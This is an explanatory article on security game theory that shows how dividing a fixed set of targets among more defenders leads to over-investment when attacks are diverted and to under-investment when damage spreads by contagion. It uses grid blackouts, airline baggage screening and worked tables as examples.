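# How splitting security decisions among more defenders changes investment in defence

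## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Electricity grids, airline networks and company computer systems consist of many parts that an attacker could damage. Sometimes one organisation decides how to protect all the parts, but more often several organisations each protect the parts they run, pay for that protection themselves and consider mainly their own losses. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, offers a way to work out how this division affects the total amount of protection. Separate owners may together buy more protection than a single owner would, or less, depending largely on how easily damage spreads from one part to another.

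### A grid with many operators

More than 60 balancing authorities run the electricity system in the United States, each keeping supply equal to demand in its own area, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works*. They are typically utilities or regional organisations formed by groups of utilities. The regional organisations own no power lines or power stations, so in their areas the system's operator is also separate from its owners.

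Electrical faults cross the borders between these areas. When supply falls below demand, the frequency of the current drops, and many generators disconnect automatically to protect themselves, which reduces supply and frequency further. In August 2003, failures in the area of one Ohio utility, FirstEnergy, led to a blackout that spread from around Akron across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada within seven minutes and shut down 263 power plants, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that 50 million people lived in the affected area, which included parts of eight states and Ontario. Investigators found no sign of an attack. The trouble had been manageable for about three and a half hours, and FirstEnergy might have averted the wider collapse by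 cutting off some of its own customers near Cleveland and Akron. Whatever its reasons for not doing so, that step would have harmed FirstEnergy and its customers, while most of the people it would have spared lived elsewhere. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, similarly concluded that local events can have system-wide effects.

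Poland's grid was attacked on 29 December 2025. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, a Polish computer emergency response team, one attacker struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. At the plant, detection software blocked the attacker's data-wiping program. At the farms, the attacker wrecked control equipment and cut the link to the distribution operator, but the farms kept producing electricity. The sites had many separate owners, and the damage mostly did not spread beyond the sites that were hit.

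Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) use the power grid as a main motivating example in *Multidefender Security Games*. Each grid operator is responsible for the reliability of its own subsystem and makes its own security decisions, even though the subsystems depend on one another. The question is whether the operators together will spend too much or too little on security. The Department of Energy's account also describes mandatory reliability standards that limit every operator's choices. Theorists usually leave such rules out at first to find out what the operators' own incentives would produce.

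### What is split, and among whom

A *target* is a single thing that someone can attack and someone else can protect, such as a substation, an airport terminal or a server. The system has *m* targets. A *defender* is an independent decision-maker that pays to protect its own targets and counts only its own losses. If *n* defenders divide the targets evenly, each has *k* = *m*/*n*. *Decentralisation* means the number *n* of defenders in a system with a fixed number *m* of targets, from 1 (central control) to *m* (one target each). A grid of 64 substations could have one defender for all of them, four defenders with 16 each, or 64 defenders with one each.

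It matters that the system is fixed, because many papers instead study what happens when new defenders bring new targets with them. *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games*, by Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan, reviews several such results under the question of how well a game "scales". In one model it describes, everybody's security depends on the sum of all efforts. As more identical players join, the investment they choose stays constant while the socially best investment rises. Lou and colleagues also add targets along with defenders in their theorems for unconnected targets. Only their network simulations keep the number of targets fixed, at 64, and vary how they are divided among defenders.

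The two comparisons can give different results because one of them also enlarges the system. Going from 2 owners to 64 by adding substations multiplies the cost of guarding everything by 32, although the attacker may still strike only one. Full protection would therefore be much less worthwhile even for a single owner of the larger system, so part of any gap between what separate owners spend and what they ought to spend comes from the system's growth. Splitting 64 existing substations among more owners changes neither the total cost of protecting them nor the total stakes.

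The measure of investment is *coverage*, written *q*, which is the probability that a target is protected when an attack comes, or that the attack fails. An operator who guards a substation on three nights in ten, chosen at random, gives it *q* = 0.3 and pays three tenths of the price of guarding it every night. In most of the models that follow, defenders buy as much coverage as they like at a set price, which is why total coverage can be too high as well as too low.

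### How damage spreads, and who attacks

*Interdependence* is how far a successful attack on one target harms others. In the network models, links join the targets, and damage passes along each link with a *spread probability* *p*. In Lou and colleagues' model, damage starts at the attacked target and has one chance to reach each neighbour. Each newly damaged target can then spread it in the same way, until no more targets are damaged.

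The other measure is the *exposure* *D*, the expected number of parties' assets lost when one target is breached. A value of 1 means no interdependence, and a value of *m* means that all the assets are lost. Suppose three substations with different owners stand in a row and *p* is one half. A breach at one end destroys that substation, spreads to the middle substation half the time and reaches the far one a quarter of the time, so *D* is 1.75. If the breach starts in the middle, *D* is 2. Exposure thus depends on where the attack lands as well as on *p*.

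Attackers differ in how much they respond to protection. A *strategic attacker* sees the coverage and picks the most rewarding target. A *random attacker* ignores protection, as in a family of models that Laszka and colleagues review, where an infection starts at a randomly chosen computer. Real attackers often fall between these types because concentrating on a chosen target takes effort. The intruder at the Polish heat and power plant, for example, spent a long time inside its network before striking. The *targeting cost* *ω* measures how much effort this concentration takes, and a high value makes the attack nearly random.

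Most models with a strategic attacker are *Stackelberg games*, in which the defenders first commit to their coverage and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. Both Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, and Lou and colleagues describe the usual convention for a single defender: if several targets look equally good, the attacker takes the one that the defender would prefer. A tiny change in coverage could lead the attacker to choose that target anyway. Lou and colleagues point out that the convention makes no sense with several defenders, because each would assume that the attacker will pick somebody else, and two neighbours could both leave their targets unprotected as a result. They instead let the attacker choose at random among equally attractive targets.

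### Equilibrium, optimum and the gap between them

A small example illustrates the remaining ideas. Operators A and B each own one substation. Losing a substation costs its owner 10, a permanent guard costs 6, and damage does not spread. A strategic attacker will strike exactly one substation, preferring an unguarded one and choosing at random with equal odds if both or neither are guarded. An attack on a guarded substation fails.

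| Who guards | Expected cost to A | Expected cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only A | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 12 |

An *externality* is an effect of one party's choice on others that the party neither pays for nor is paid for. When A hires a guard and B has none, B's expected cost rises from 5 to 10, and A does not compensate B.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no defender can gain by changing only its own choice. Both operators guarding is an equilibrium, because an operator that removed its guard would save 6 but lose 10. Nobody guarding is also an equilibrium if each operator must choose between a permanent guard and none. It stops being one if they can guard part of the time, because guarding one night in a hundred costs A only 0.06 and is enough to send the attacker to B.

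The *social optimum* is the investment that a single decision-maker counting everyone's losses and costs would choose. Here it is no guards, at a total cost of 10, because two guards would cost 12 to prevent a loss of 10.

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum. If there are several equilibria, the worst one is usually used. In the example the price of anarchy is 12/10, or 1.2. A value of 1 would mean that the total cost in equilibrium is the same as at the optimum.

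Some of these games have no exact equilibrium, so theorists look for an *approximate equilibrium*, in which no defender could gain more than a small amount *ε* by changing its choice. Lou and colleagues use the one with the smallest *ε* as their prediction. If a lost substation in the example above instead costs 6 and a permanent guard costs 10, then by their formula each operator covers its substation with probability 0.6, and neither could save more than 1.2 by changing its choice.

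*Over-investment* means investing more than the social optimum, and *under-investment* means investing less, whatever the absolute level of risk. In the changed example, a single owner would again buy no guards, so coverage of 0.6 is far too much and the price of anarchy is 2.4, yet the attack still succeeds four times in ten. Conversely, if the best coverage for some system were 0.95 and its owners chose 0.9, they would be under-investing even though the system withstands most attacks. Laszka and colleagues similarly point out that players who invest beyond the social optimum get more security but are worse off economically, because the extra protection costs more than it is worth.

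### Two forces, and the research that brought them together

*Attack diversion* occurs when protecting one target sends the attacker to another, which harms others. *Contagion spillover* occurs when protecting one target also lowers the risk to targets it could infect, which benefits others. Defenders who ignore the harm to others tend to invest too much in protection, and those who ignore the benefit tend to invest too little. The same investment can have both effects. *United We Fall* (2024), a study of games on several connected networks, gives the example of a firm whose better cybersecurity lowers the risk for partners that share its operations but can also make a similar, weaker firm the more attractive victim.

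Research on the two effects began separately. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked whether firms have adequate reason to protect themselves when their risk depends on what others do, with airlines deciding whether to screen baggage as the main case. They assumed that security does not change the chance of an attack, so their airlines face contagion but not diversion. Economists and computer scientists have widely adopted their framework. For example, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases its under-investment theorem on the same externality. Laszka and colleagues note that most of this work focuses on how protection benefits others. Diversion is harder to observe, since outsiders seldom know what attackers want or where they would have gone instead.

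Computer scientists, meanwhile, were building Stackelberg games in which an attacker observes a single defender's strategy before choosing a target. Sinha and colleagues trace how these games came into use: a system for randomising road checkpoints at Los Angeles airport in 2007, a scheduler for US air marshals in use from 2009, and patrol plans for the Coast Guard. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), who worked on the airport and air marshal systems, describe the air marshal scheduler as the same kind of game turned into a massive scheduling problem. A single defender with many targets takes full account of where the attacker will go next, because a diverted attack falls on another of its own targets and harms no other defender.

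Putting several defenders into such a game makes both effects possible at once. Some earlier models had contagion and an attacker who observes the defences, but they gave each defender one target, so they could not represent a moderate split. Lou and colleagues let each defender have many targets. In *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018) later confirmed that an exact equilibrium may not exist when defenders do not coordinate, although under mild assumptions an approximate one exists for any *ε* above zero.

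The central result comes from simulations by Lou and colleagues. When interdependence is weak, dividing the 64 targets among more defenders pushes them towards over-investment, most of all when each has a single target. When interdependence is strong, under-investment dominates, and a moderate split can do worse than a complete one. With a few defenders, investment can fall far short of the social optimum, while with one defender per target it often returns close to it. These results are approximate equilibria computed on model networks, so they describe what self-interested defenders would do under the stated rules, not what real organisations spend on security. Lou and colleagues also have proofs for the limiting case in which damage does not spread.

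## Attack diversion: why defenders of unconnected targets protect too much

When damage does not spread, one defender's protection can affect the others only by diverting attacks. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) describes this effect for burglary. A thief who sees iron bars on the windows of one house may choose another, but a safe that nobody can see from outside diverts no one. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games*, by Lou and Vorobeychik, models diversion as a game and solves it exactly, and a longer study by Lou and colleagues includes the same theorems. In every version of the game, separate defenders protect at least as much as a single decision-maker would, and usually a good deal more.

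### One target each

In the simplest, baseline model, each of *n* defenders owns one target. Losing it costs the defender *v*, and guarding it all the time costs *c*. The attacker strikes the target with the lowest coverage, choosing with equal odds among any that tie.

Suppose that all the defenders choose the same coverage *q*. Each pays *qc* for guards and has one chance in *n* of receiving the attack, which succeeds with probability 1 − *q*. The expected cost to each defender is therefore

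*qc* + (1 − *q*) × *v*/*n*.

With 20 defenders, *v* = 10, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, each defender pays 0.5 for guards and expects to lose 0.25 to the attacker, for a total of 0.75. If one defender raises its coverage to 0.51, the attacker will certainly strike one of the other 19. The defender with the higher coverage then pays 0.51 for guards and expects to lose nothing, which saves it 0.24.

The same move works at any common coverage below 1. Raising coverage by a small amount *δ* costs *δc* and saves the defender its whole share of the expected loss, (1 − *q*) × *v*/*n*. The saving does not depend on *δ*, so a small enough raise always costs less than it saves. Even at a coverage of 0.99, each of the 20 defenders expects to lose 0.005 and can avoid that loss by spending another 0.001 on guards. All of them have the same reason to do so, and the common level gradually rises.

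Unequal coverage cannot be an equilibrium either. A defender whose coverage is above the lowest faces no attack, so it can save money by cutting its coverage to just above the lowest. That leaves full protection of every target as the only possible equilibrium. A defender that then cuts its coverage to *q*′ < 1 becomes the single weakest target. It saves (1 − *q*′) × *c* on guards and expects to lose (1 − *q*′) × *v*, so it gains nothing if *v* ≥ *c*. A Nash equilibrium therefore exists exactly when *v* ≥ *c*, and in it every defender guards its target all the time.

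A single decision-maker who owned all *n* targets would have to raise coverage on every target at once, because the attacker would otherwise go to whichever one was left out. Full coverage costs *nc* but prevents only one loss of *v*, because there is only one attack. Total cost changes linearly with coverage, so the best choice is full protection if *v* ≥ *nc* and no protection otherwise.

If *v* lies between *c* and *nc*, separate defenders buy full protection, while a single defender of all the targets would buy none. Their total cost is *nc* and the lowest possible is *v*, so the price of anarchy is *nc*/*v*. With *v* = 10 and *c* = 1, it is 1 for up to ten defenders, 2 for 20 and 10 for 100. For the two operators in the earlier example, with a loss of 10 and guards costing 6 each, the same formula gives 2 × 6/10 = 1.2.

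*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) had already studied a related game, the "weakest-target" game. In the version closest to the baseline model, the attacker strikes the least protected player, or all of them if several tie, and is less likely to succeed the higher that protection is. Players can also buy insurance against the loss. If protection costs no more than insurance, the only equilibrium without randomising is full protection by everyone. If it costs more, no equilibrium without randomising exists, nor does one exist in a harsher version where the attack on the least protected players always succeeds. Unless protection is very cheap, a planner would leave one player exposed and have the others protect themselves slightly more. The exposed player could even be a *honeypot*, a computer set up to attract attackers, so that little is lost in a break-in. The baseline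 model of Lou and Vorobeychik has no such low-value decoy because every target is worth *v*, so a planner can do no better than accept the loss of one ordinary target.

### Several targets each

Now let each defender own *k* targets, so that the system has *nk* of them. To send the attacker to another defender, a defender has to raise coverage on all *k* of its targets, because raising it on only some would move the attack to another of its own. This costs *kδc* instead of *δc*, but the defender can still make that cost as small as it likes, and the saving is the same as before. Full protection therefore remains the only possible equilibrium.

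A defender with more targets does have more reason to stop protecting them. Guarding *k* targets costs *kc*, but the attacker will strike only one. A defender that dismisses all its guards saves *kc* and loses *v*, so full protection is an equilibrium only if *v* ≥ *kc*. With *v* = 10 and *c* = 1, a defender would keep its guards with 8 targets but dismiss them all with 16.

If *v* is less than *kc*, the game has no exact equilibrium. If two defenders with 32 targets each started with almost no coverage and took turns responding to each other, each would raise its coverage slightly above the other's to divert the attacker. When coverage reached about 0.31, a defender would be spending 32 × 0.31, or about 10, on guards, which is as much as it would lose in a certain and successful attack. Going any higher would cost more than giving up, so one of them would drop to zero. The other could then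 cut back to just above zero, and coverage would start rising again.

For such cases Lou and Vorobeychik predict the approximate equilibrium with the smallest *ε*, which here is the most that any defender could save by changing its own coverage. At a common coverage *q*, a defender has two ways to save:

- It can raise its coverage very slightly and avoid its share of the expected loss, saving almost (1 − *q*) × *v*/*n*.
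- It can dismiss all its guards and take the attack, saving (1 − *q*) × *v*/*n* + *kqc* − *v*.

The saving from a slight raise shrinks as *q* increases. Giving up becomes the better of the two once the guards cost more than the target is worth, that is, once *kqc* exceeds *v*, and from there the possible saving grows with *q*. The largest saving is therefore smallest where *kqc* = *v*, at a coverage of

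*q* = *v*/(*kc*), with *ε* = *v*(*kc* − *v*)/(*cnk*).

Defenders have the least incentive to change strategy at this point, but the theorem does not imply that they would settle there. The price of anarchy in this range is *n* + 1 − *v*/(*kc*), which rises towards *n* + 1 as each defender holds more targets.

### Splitting the same 64 targets

In the theorems so far, the number of targets grows with the number of defenders. Neither paper works out what happens when a fixed set of unconnected targets is divided among more defenders, but the answer follows from the theorems if *k* is set to *m*/*n*. The table does this for *m* = 64, *v* = 10 and *c* = 1. Guarding every target would cost 64 to prevent a loss of 10, so the optimum is no protection.

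| Defenders (*n*) | Targets each (*k*) | Coverage (*q*) | Spent on guards | Expected loss | Total cost | Price of anarchy | *ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.31 | 20 | 6.9 | 26.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.63 | 40 | 3.75 | 43.75 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 or more | 8 or fewer | 1 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 6.4 | 0 |

Over-investment rises with decentralisation and then levels off. The column for guards shows why. As long as no exact equilibrium exists, each defender spends *kqc* = *v*, which is 10 here, however many targets it has. Two defenders spend 20 between them and four spend 40. Seven would spend more than enough to guard all 64 targets, so from about that point coverage is complete and further splitting changes nothing. (Seven does not divide 64 evenly, which is why the table goes straight to eight.)

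The price of anarchy in a fixed system can therefore never exceed *mc*/*v*, which is 6.4 in this case. Lou and Vorobeychik correctly describe it as unbounded in the baseline and multi-target models, because they compare systems in which more defenders also means more targets to guard. The bound applies when a regulator is thinking of breaking up an existing grid, because the number of targets stays the same.

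If each target were worth 40 instead of 10, two defenders would already protect everything, because guarding 32 targets would cost each of them less than losing one. The waste would be proportionally smaller, though, because they would spend 64 in total, against an optimal cost of 40. If each target were worth 64 or more, a single decision-maker would also protect everything, so splitting would add no waste. Over-investment is proportionally worst when targets are worth little compared with the cost of guarding the whole system.

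The prediction for two defenders is weak, because each could save about 3.4 of its total cost of about 13.4, roughly a quarter, by either raising its coverage slightly or giving up. A defender has no obvious reason to forgo that saving. Moreover, in the turn-taking story above, 0.31 is the highest coverage the two would reach before one gave up, so their average would be lower. With four defenders the possible saving is about 9 per cent of each one's cost, and with eight or more the equilibrium is exact.

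*Contagion and Observability In Security Domains* (Bachrach, Draief and Goyal, 2013) avoids this weakness by letting defenders choose their security levels at random, with the attacker seeing the chosen levels before striking. An exact equilibrium then exists even though no fixed choice is stable. The model has two defenders with one target each and a smoother link between spending and safety. Without contagion, the two invest 1.33 in total on average. The paper puts the optimum at roughly 0.6, but under its own Theorem 2 the optimum is zero when contagion is this weak, so the excess is larger than reported.

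The same device works for the 64 targets. Suppose each defender draws one coverage level for all its targets, and the attacker sees the levels drawn but not which nights the guards will be on duty. In equilibrium, two defenders draw levels between 0 and 0.31, averaging about 0.18, and four defenders draw levels between 0 and 0.63, averaging about 0.53. A draw of zero brings a certain loss of 10, and every other level in the range must be equally good for the defender, so each defender's expected cost is exactly 10. The total is 20 for two defenders and 40 for four, compared with 26.9 and 43.75 in the table. The approximate equilibrium in the table therefore overstates the waste, especially for two defenders, but total cost still rises with each split until every target is under guard.

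Each defender's expected cost is 10, so all the spending on protection has left the defenders no better off than if each had no guards and the attacker always came to it. Bachrach and colleagues find the same in their own model, where competition to avoid the attack uses up everything the defenders could have gained from protection.

### Counting the targets that the attacker leaves alone

In the models so far, a defender loses nothing but the expense of guards when the attacker ignores its target. Lou and Vorobeychik also solve a general model in which a target has three possible values to its defender. From worst to best, these are Uᵘ if the attacker strikes it unguarded, Uᶜ if the attacker strikes it while guarded, and Ω if the attacker leaves it alone. The earlier models are the special case in which Uᵘ is −*v* and the other two are zero. The price of anarchy makes sense only if all three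 values are zero or negative, or all are zero or positive, and Lou and Vorobeychik work with the negative case. A negative Ω might represent a substation's ordinary running costs.

If Uᶜ is lower than Ω, even an attack that fails does some harm. This gives defenders another reason to want the attacker elsewhere, and it makes full protection easier to sustain. The condition for an equilibrium is now

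Uᶜ − Uᵘ ≥ *kc* − (*n* − 1)(Ω − Uᶜ)/*n*.

The left side is the harm a guard prevents when the attack comes. Without the last term, the condition would be the earlier *v* ≥ *kc*. The last term is needed because a defender that dismisses its guards is attacked for certain instead of one time in *n*, so it also bears the harm of being chosen more often. If the condition fails, the best approximate equilibrium has coverage (Ω − Uᵘ)/(*kc*).

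Over-investment is therefore at least as strong as before, but for a fixed number of targets per defender, the price of anarchy no longer grows without limit as defenders join. It approaches 1 − *c*/Ω when the equilibrium is exact and 1 + (Uᵘ − Ω)/(*k*Ω) when it is approximate. Lou and Vorobeychik find this surprising and regard the unbounded result as a special case that arises only when Ω is zero.

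A numerical example explains most of the overprotection. It uses their illustrative values, *c* = 1, Ω = −1, Uᶜ = −2 and Uᵘ = −10, and gives each defender one target.

| Defenders, one target each | Cost at the optimum | Cost in equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 21 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 100 | 109 | 201 | 1.84 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 2,001 | 1.98 | 992 |

The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost settles near 2, while the amount of money wasted keeps growing by 1 with every defender. The ratio stays low because each new target adds a standing cost of 1 to both the equilibrium and the optimum. Subtracting the optimum from the equilibrium cancels this standing cost. In an exact equilibrium, the excess is *nkc* − (Uᶜ − Uᵘ), which does not contain Ω.

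The same thing happens when each defender's holding grows and the number of defenders stays fixed. The approximate price of anarchy then tends to 1, but splitting still adds an excess cost, which tends to *n*(Ω − Uᵘ), or 18 for two defenders with the values above. The ratio tends to 1 because this excess is small next to the running costs of thousands of targets. The excess cost is therefore a better measure than the ratio for deciding how much it is worth spending on a merger or a coordinating body.

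For a fixed system of 64 targets, the general model gives excess costs similar to those of the simpler one. With these values, the optimum has a total cost of 73, of which 63 is the standing cost of the targets that the attacker leaves alone. The total is 88.75 with two defenders, 104.5 with four and 129 with eight or more. The excess over the optimum is thus about 16, 32 and 56, close to the 17, 34 and 54 in the earlier table, although the price of anarchy peaks at 1.8 instead of 6.4.

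Theorem 9 in both papers seems to contain a misprint. It gives the value of the optimum without protection as Uᵘ + (*n* − 1)Ω. With *nk* targets and one attack, the attacker leaves *nk* − 1 targets alone, so the last term should be (*nk* − 1)Ω. The formulas for the price of anarchy later in the same section do use *nk* − 1. The two versions agree when each defender has one target, but with 64 targets and two defenders the printed version counts one untouched target instead of 63, which gives an optimum of 11 instead of 73.

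### One attack, wherever it lands

The whole argument depends on the assumption that exactly one attack always occurs. In the equations, the attack probabilities of all the targets add up to 1 whatever the defenders do. When one of 20 defenders with coverage 0.5 moves to 0.51, its expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0, and the combined expected loss of the other 19 rises by exactly 0.25. The system's total cost therefore rises by the 0.01 spent on extra guards. From the defender's point of view, those guards return 25 times what they cost, but for the system they only move the loss from one target to others.

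If all defenders raise protection together, the total loss falls because the attack is more likely to fail wherever it lands. But that benefit is worth at most *v*, while the spending needed to achieve it rises with the number of targets. Bono (2026) similarly argues in *The Adversarial Discount*, though he does not prove it within his model, that firms using AI in cyber defence over-invest in private defence because it mainly redirects attackers.

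The result also depends on all targets being worth the same. If they are not, diverting an attack can reduce the total loss. Suppose one operator would lose 100 and its neighbour 2. If neither has guards and the attacker is equally likely to strike either, the expected loss is 51. A little coverage on the more valuable substation sends the attacker to the other one and lowers the loss to 2. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* (2006) makes this case for crime in general. People whom a crime would harm more tend to take more precautions, so some of the crime they divert ends up where it does less damage. The two operators would not stay at that outcome, since the neighbour could also add some coverage and send the attacker back. Still, the example shows that the waste in the equal-value model is a worst case, not a general rule. Lou and Vorobeychik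 name the symmetry between defenders as a limitation of their work.

Unequal target values only weaken the conclusion that defenders protect too much, but an attacker who might choose not to attack could reverse it. In Lou and Vorobeychik's model, the attacker strikes even when every target is fully protected and the attack is certain to fail. But in Shavell's model of theft, when all households take precautions, theft becomes less rewarding and thieves attempt less of it. A household acting alone ignores this benefit to the others, so its visible precautions may fall short of what the households would choose jointly, though they may also exceed it.

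## Contagion: why defenders protect too little when damage spreads

Attack diversion requires an attacker who reacts to protection, and many hazards do not react. *Protecting shared information in networks* (De Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of WannaCry, a program that infected about 200,000 computers in 2017, including some at Britain's National Health Service and at Renault, because their operators had not installed an available software patch. When the damage from such a hazard spreads, contagion is the only spillover, so one would expect defenders to protect too little. The shortfall depends on how far the damage spreads and on whether a defender's protection stops damage that arrives from others, which differs from model to model.

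### Two airlines

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. It had travelled in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and London without inspection at either transfer airport. In Kunreuther and Heal's model of this kind of risk, airlines can screen the bags their own passengers check in but have no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines.

Two identical airlines each decide whether to screen, at a cost of *c* per trip. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability *p* (the direct risk) of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability *q* (the infection risk) of loading one that explodes on the other airline's plane. An explosion costs the airline that suffers it *L*, and a second one would add nothing to the loss. The table gives one airline's expected cost, first as a formula and then for Kunreuther and Heal's illustrative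 values of *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 185.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This airline screens** | *c* = 185 | *c* + *qL* = 285 |
| **This airline does not** | *pL* = 200 | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = 280 |

If the other airline screens, screening costs 185 and prevents an expected loss of 200, so it is worthwhile whenever *c* is below *pL*. If the other airline does not screen, one trip in ten ends in an explosion that this airline's screening cannot prevent, so screening is worth only nine tenths as much. It is then worthwhile only if *c* is below *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, which is 180.

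When screening costs each airline 185, between the two thresholds, there are two equilibria. Either both airlines screen, at a total cost of 370, or neither does, at a total cost of 560. The price of anarchy is therefore about 1.5. Each airline would screen if it were sure the other would.

If screening costs less than 180, both airlines screen, whatever each expects the other to do. Between 180 and 200, they may under-invest. Between 200 and 280, neither screens, although both would be better off if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to screen would not solve it, because each airline would gain by breaking its promise. Above 280, screening costs more than it is worth even to the two airlines together. The airlines do not over-invest in any of these ranges.

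### Tipping

When there are two equilibria, one party's switch can lead the others to switch too. If neither airline screens and one starts, the other then gains by following. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, call this *tipping* and show that, when the parties are unequal, some have far more influence than others.

In one example, three computers share a network. The first two each have a 0.1 chance of catching a virus from outside and passing it to every other machine. The third has a 0.5 chance of passing on a virus. An infection costs a machine's owner 1,000, and protecting either of the first two costs 85. Protection stops a virus from outside but not one that arrives through the network.

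If nobody has protection, the first computer escapes infection by the other two with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Protecting it is worth 0.1 × 0.45 × 1,000 = 45, which is less than protection costs. If the third owner buys protection, that value doubles to 90, and the first two owners buy protection too.

Heal and Kunreuther do not give the cost of protecting the third computer. Suppose it is 450 and the computer's direct risk is 0.5. Protection would be worth only 405 to the owner if the other two computers were unprotected, so the owner would not buy it. Once the others were protected, it would be worth 500, so the owner would keep it. A temporary incentive for this one owner could therefore lead all three to protect their computers permanently. When each party would harm all the others equally, the smallest group that can tip the rest into buying protection consists of the parties that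 would do the most harm.

### More parties

The effect of adding parties depends on whether the same threat can do damage more than once. A bomb explodes only once, so with more airlines a transferred bag is less likely to reach any particular one. Kunreuther and Heal find that the number of airlines hardly matters, since with ten airlines the lower threshold is 180.9 instead of 180, and it never rises above 181.

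A computer virus can damage every machine it reaches. If *n* computers belong to different owners and none of the others is protected, an owner gains from buying protection only if its cost *c* is below *p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹*L*. With the airline numbers, this threshold is 180 for two computers, 77 for ten, 27 for twenty and about 1 for fifty. It falls because each additional unprotected machine makes it more likely that a virus will arrive through the network and damage the owner's computer despite the protection.

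Universal protection remains an equilibrium as long as *c* is below 200, but it becomes fragile. At a cost of 185, a single unprotected computer reduces the value of protection for every other owner to 180, so they all stop protecting their computers. Universal screening among the ten airlines is much more stable, because at the same cost an airline continues to screen until seven of the other nine have stopped.

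These comparisons add computers along with owners. Kunreuther and Heal do not divide a fixed network among different numbers of owners, but their assumptions determine what would happen. An owner with *k* of the *m* computers does best to protect either all of them or none. If no other owner has protection, it protects its computers when *c* is below

*L*(1 − *q*)ᵐ⁻ᵏ × [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻¹].

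If all the other owners have protection, the factor (1 − *q*)ᵐ⁻ᵏ drops out. The table shows the results for 16 computers, again with *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 1,000.

| Owners | Computers each | Highest cost at which an owner protects if no other does | Highest cost at which an owner protects if all others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 835 | 835 |
| 2 | 8 | 266 | 617 |
| 4 | 4 | 118 | 417 |
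| 8 | 2 | 64 | 280 |
| 16 | 1 | 41 | 200 |

A single owner protects every computer if protection costs less than 835 per computer, which is also the social optimum. If it costs 300, two or four owners might buy it, depending on what each expects the others to do. Eight or more owners will not, and the price of anarchy is then 835/300, or about 2.8. Each further split lowers both the cost below which owners always protect and the cost above which they never do, because each owner considers the damage to fewer of the computers it could infect.

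### The exact size of the shortfall

In these games, each party protects either fully or not at all. De Witte and colleagues instead let each party choose any level of coverage, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how far investment falls short. Below, *p* is again the spread probability and *q* is coverage.

In this model, *m* parties each own one confidential document. Copies pass along each network link with probability *p*, so each party also stores some of the others' documents. An intruder attacks one party at random and, if the attack succeeds, steals everything stored there. The exposure *D* is the expected number of documents in one party's store, including its own. A party loses 1 if its document is stolen, wherever the theft happens. Coverage of *q* costs ½*αq*², where the *cost parameter* *α* is at least 1, so each extra bit of protection costs more than the last.

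A party comes under attack with probability 1/*m*. Raising its coverage by a small amount *δ* therefore saves it *δ*/*m* in expected loss of its own document and costs it *αqδ*. The two balance at

*q* = 1/(*αm*).

The same extra coverage also protects all the other documents in the store, so for everyone together it saves *Dδ*/*m*. The social optimum is therefore

*q* = *D*/(*αm*).

These formulas hold for a random attack on networks in which every party has the same exposure. Investment falls short of the optimum by a factor of exactly *D*. Equilibrium investment does not depend on the network, because a party cannot protect the copies of its document that others hold. If the parties share more, the optimum rises while their investment stays the same.

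A large shortfall in investment can add little to costs. The extra cost per party is (*D* − 1)²/(2*αm*²), which grows with the square of the exposure to others. Suppose 20 firms form a ring, each sharing with its two neighbours, with *p* = 0.5 and *α* = 1. *D* is then about 3, so each firm chooses coverage of 0.05 when 0.15 would be best. This raises its total cost from 0.139 to 0.144, or less than 4 per cent. If every firm holds every document, the best coverage is 1 but the firms still choose 0.05, which raises the cost per firm from 0.50 to 0.95.

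The same reasoning extends to owners with several targets each, a case that de Witte and colleagues do not consider. Each owner sets its coverage in proportion to the number of its own documents that a breach would expose. If every breach exposes everything and *α* = 1, *n* owners each choose a coverage of 1/*n*. For 64 targets, one owner chooses 1, two choose 0.5, four choose 0.25 and 64 choose about 0.016. The price of anarchy is 1, 1.25, 1.56 and 1.97 respectively. In this model a moderate split never does worse than a complete one. De Witte and colleagues also solve a version with a strategic attacker, in which diversion pushes investment up.

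### When one party's protection replaces another's

In the airline game, protection by others makes a party's own protection more valuable, because less of it is wasted. In the model of de Witte and colleagues, protection by others doesn't change the value of a party's own. With vaccination, which Kunreuther and Heal also discuss, protection by others makes it less valuable. A vaccine works against a disease wherever it comes from, and if everybody else is vaccinated, there is little left to protect against. Economists call choices like this *strategic substitutes*, meaning that the more one party does, the less the others want to do.

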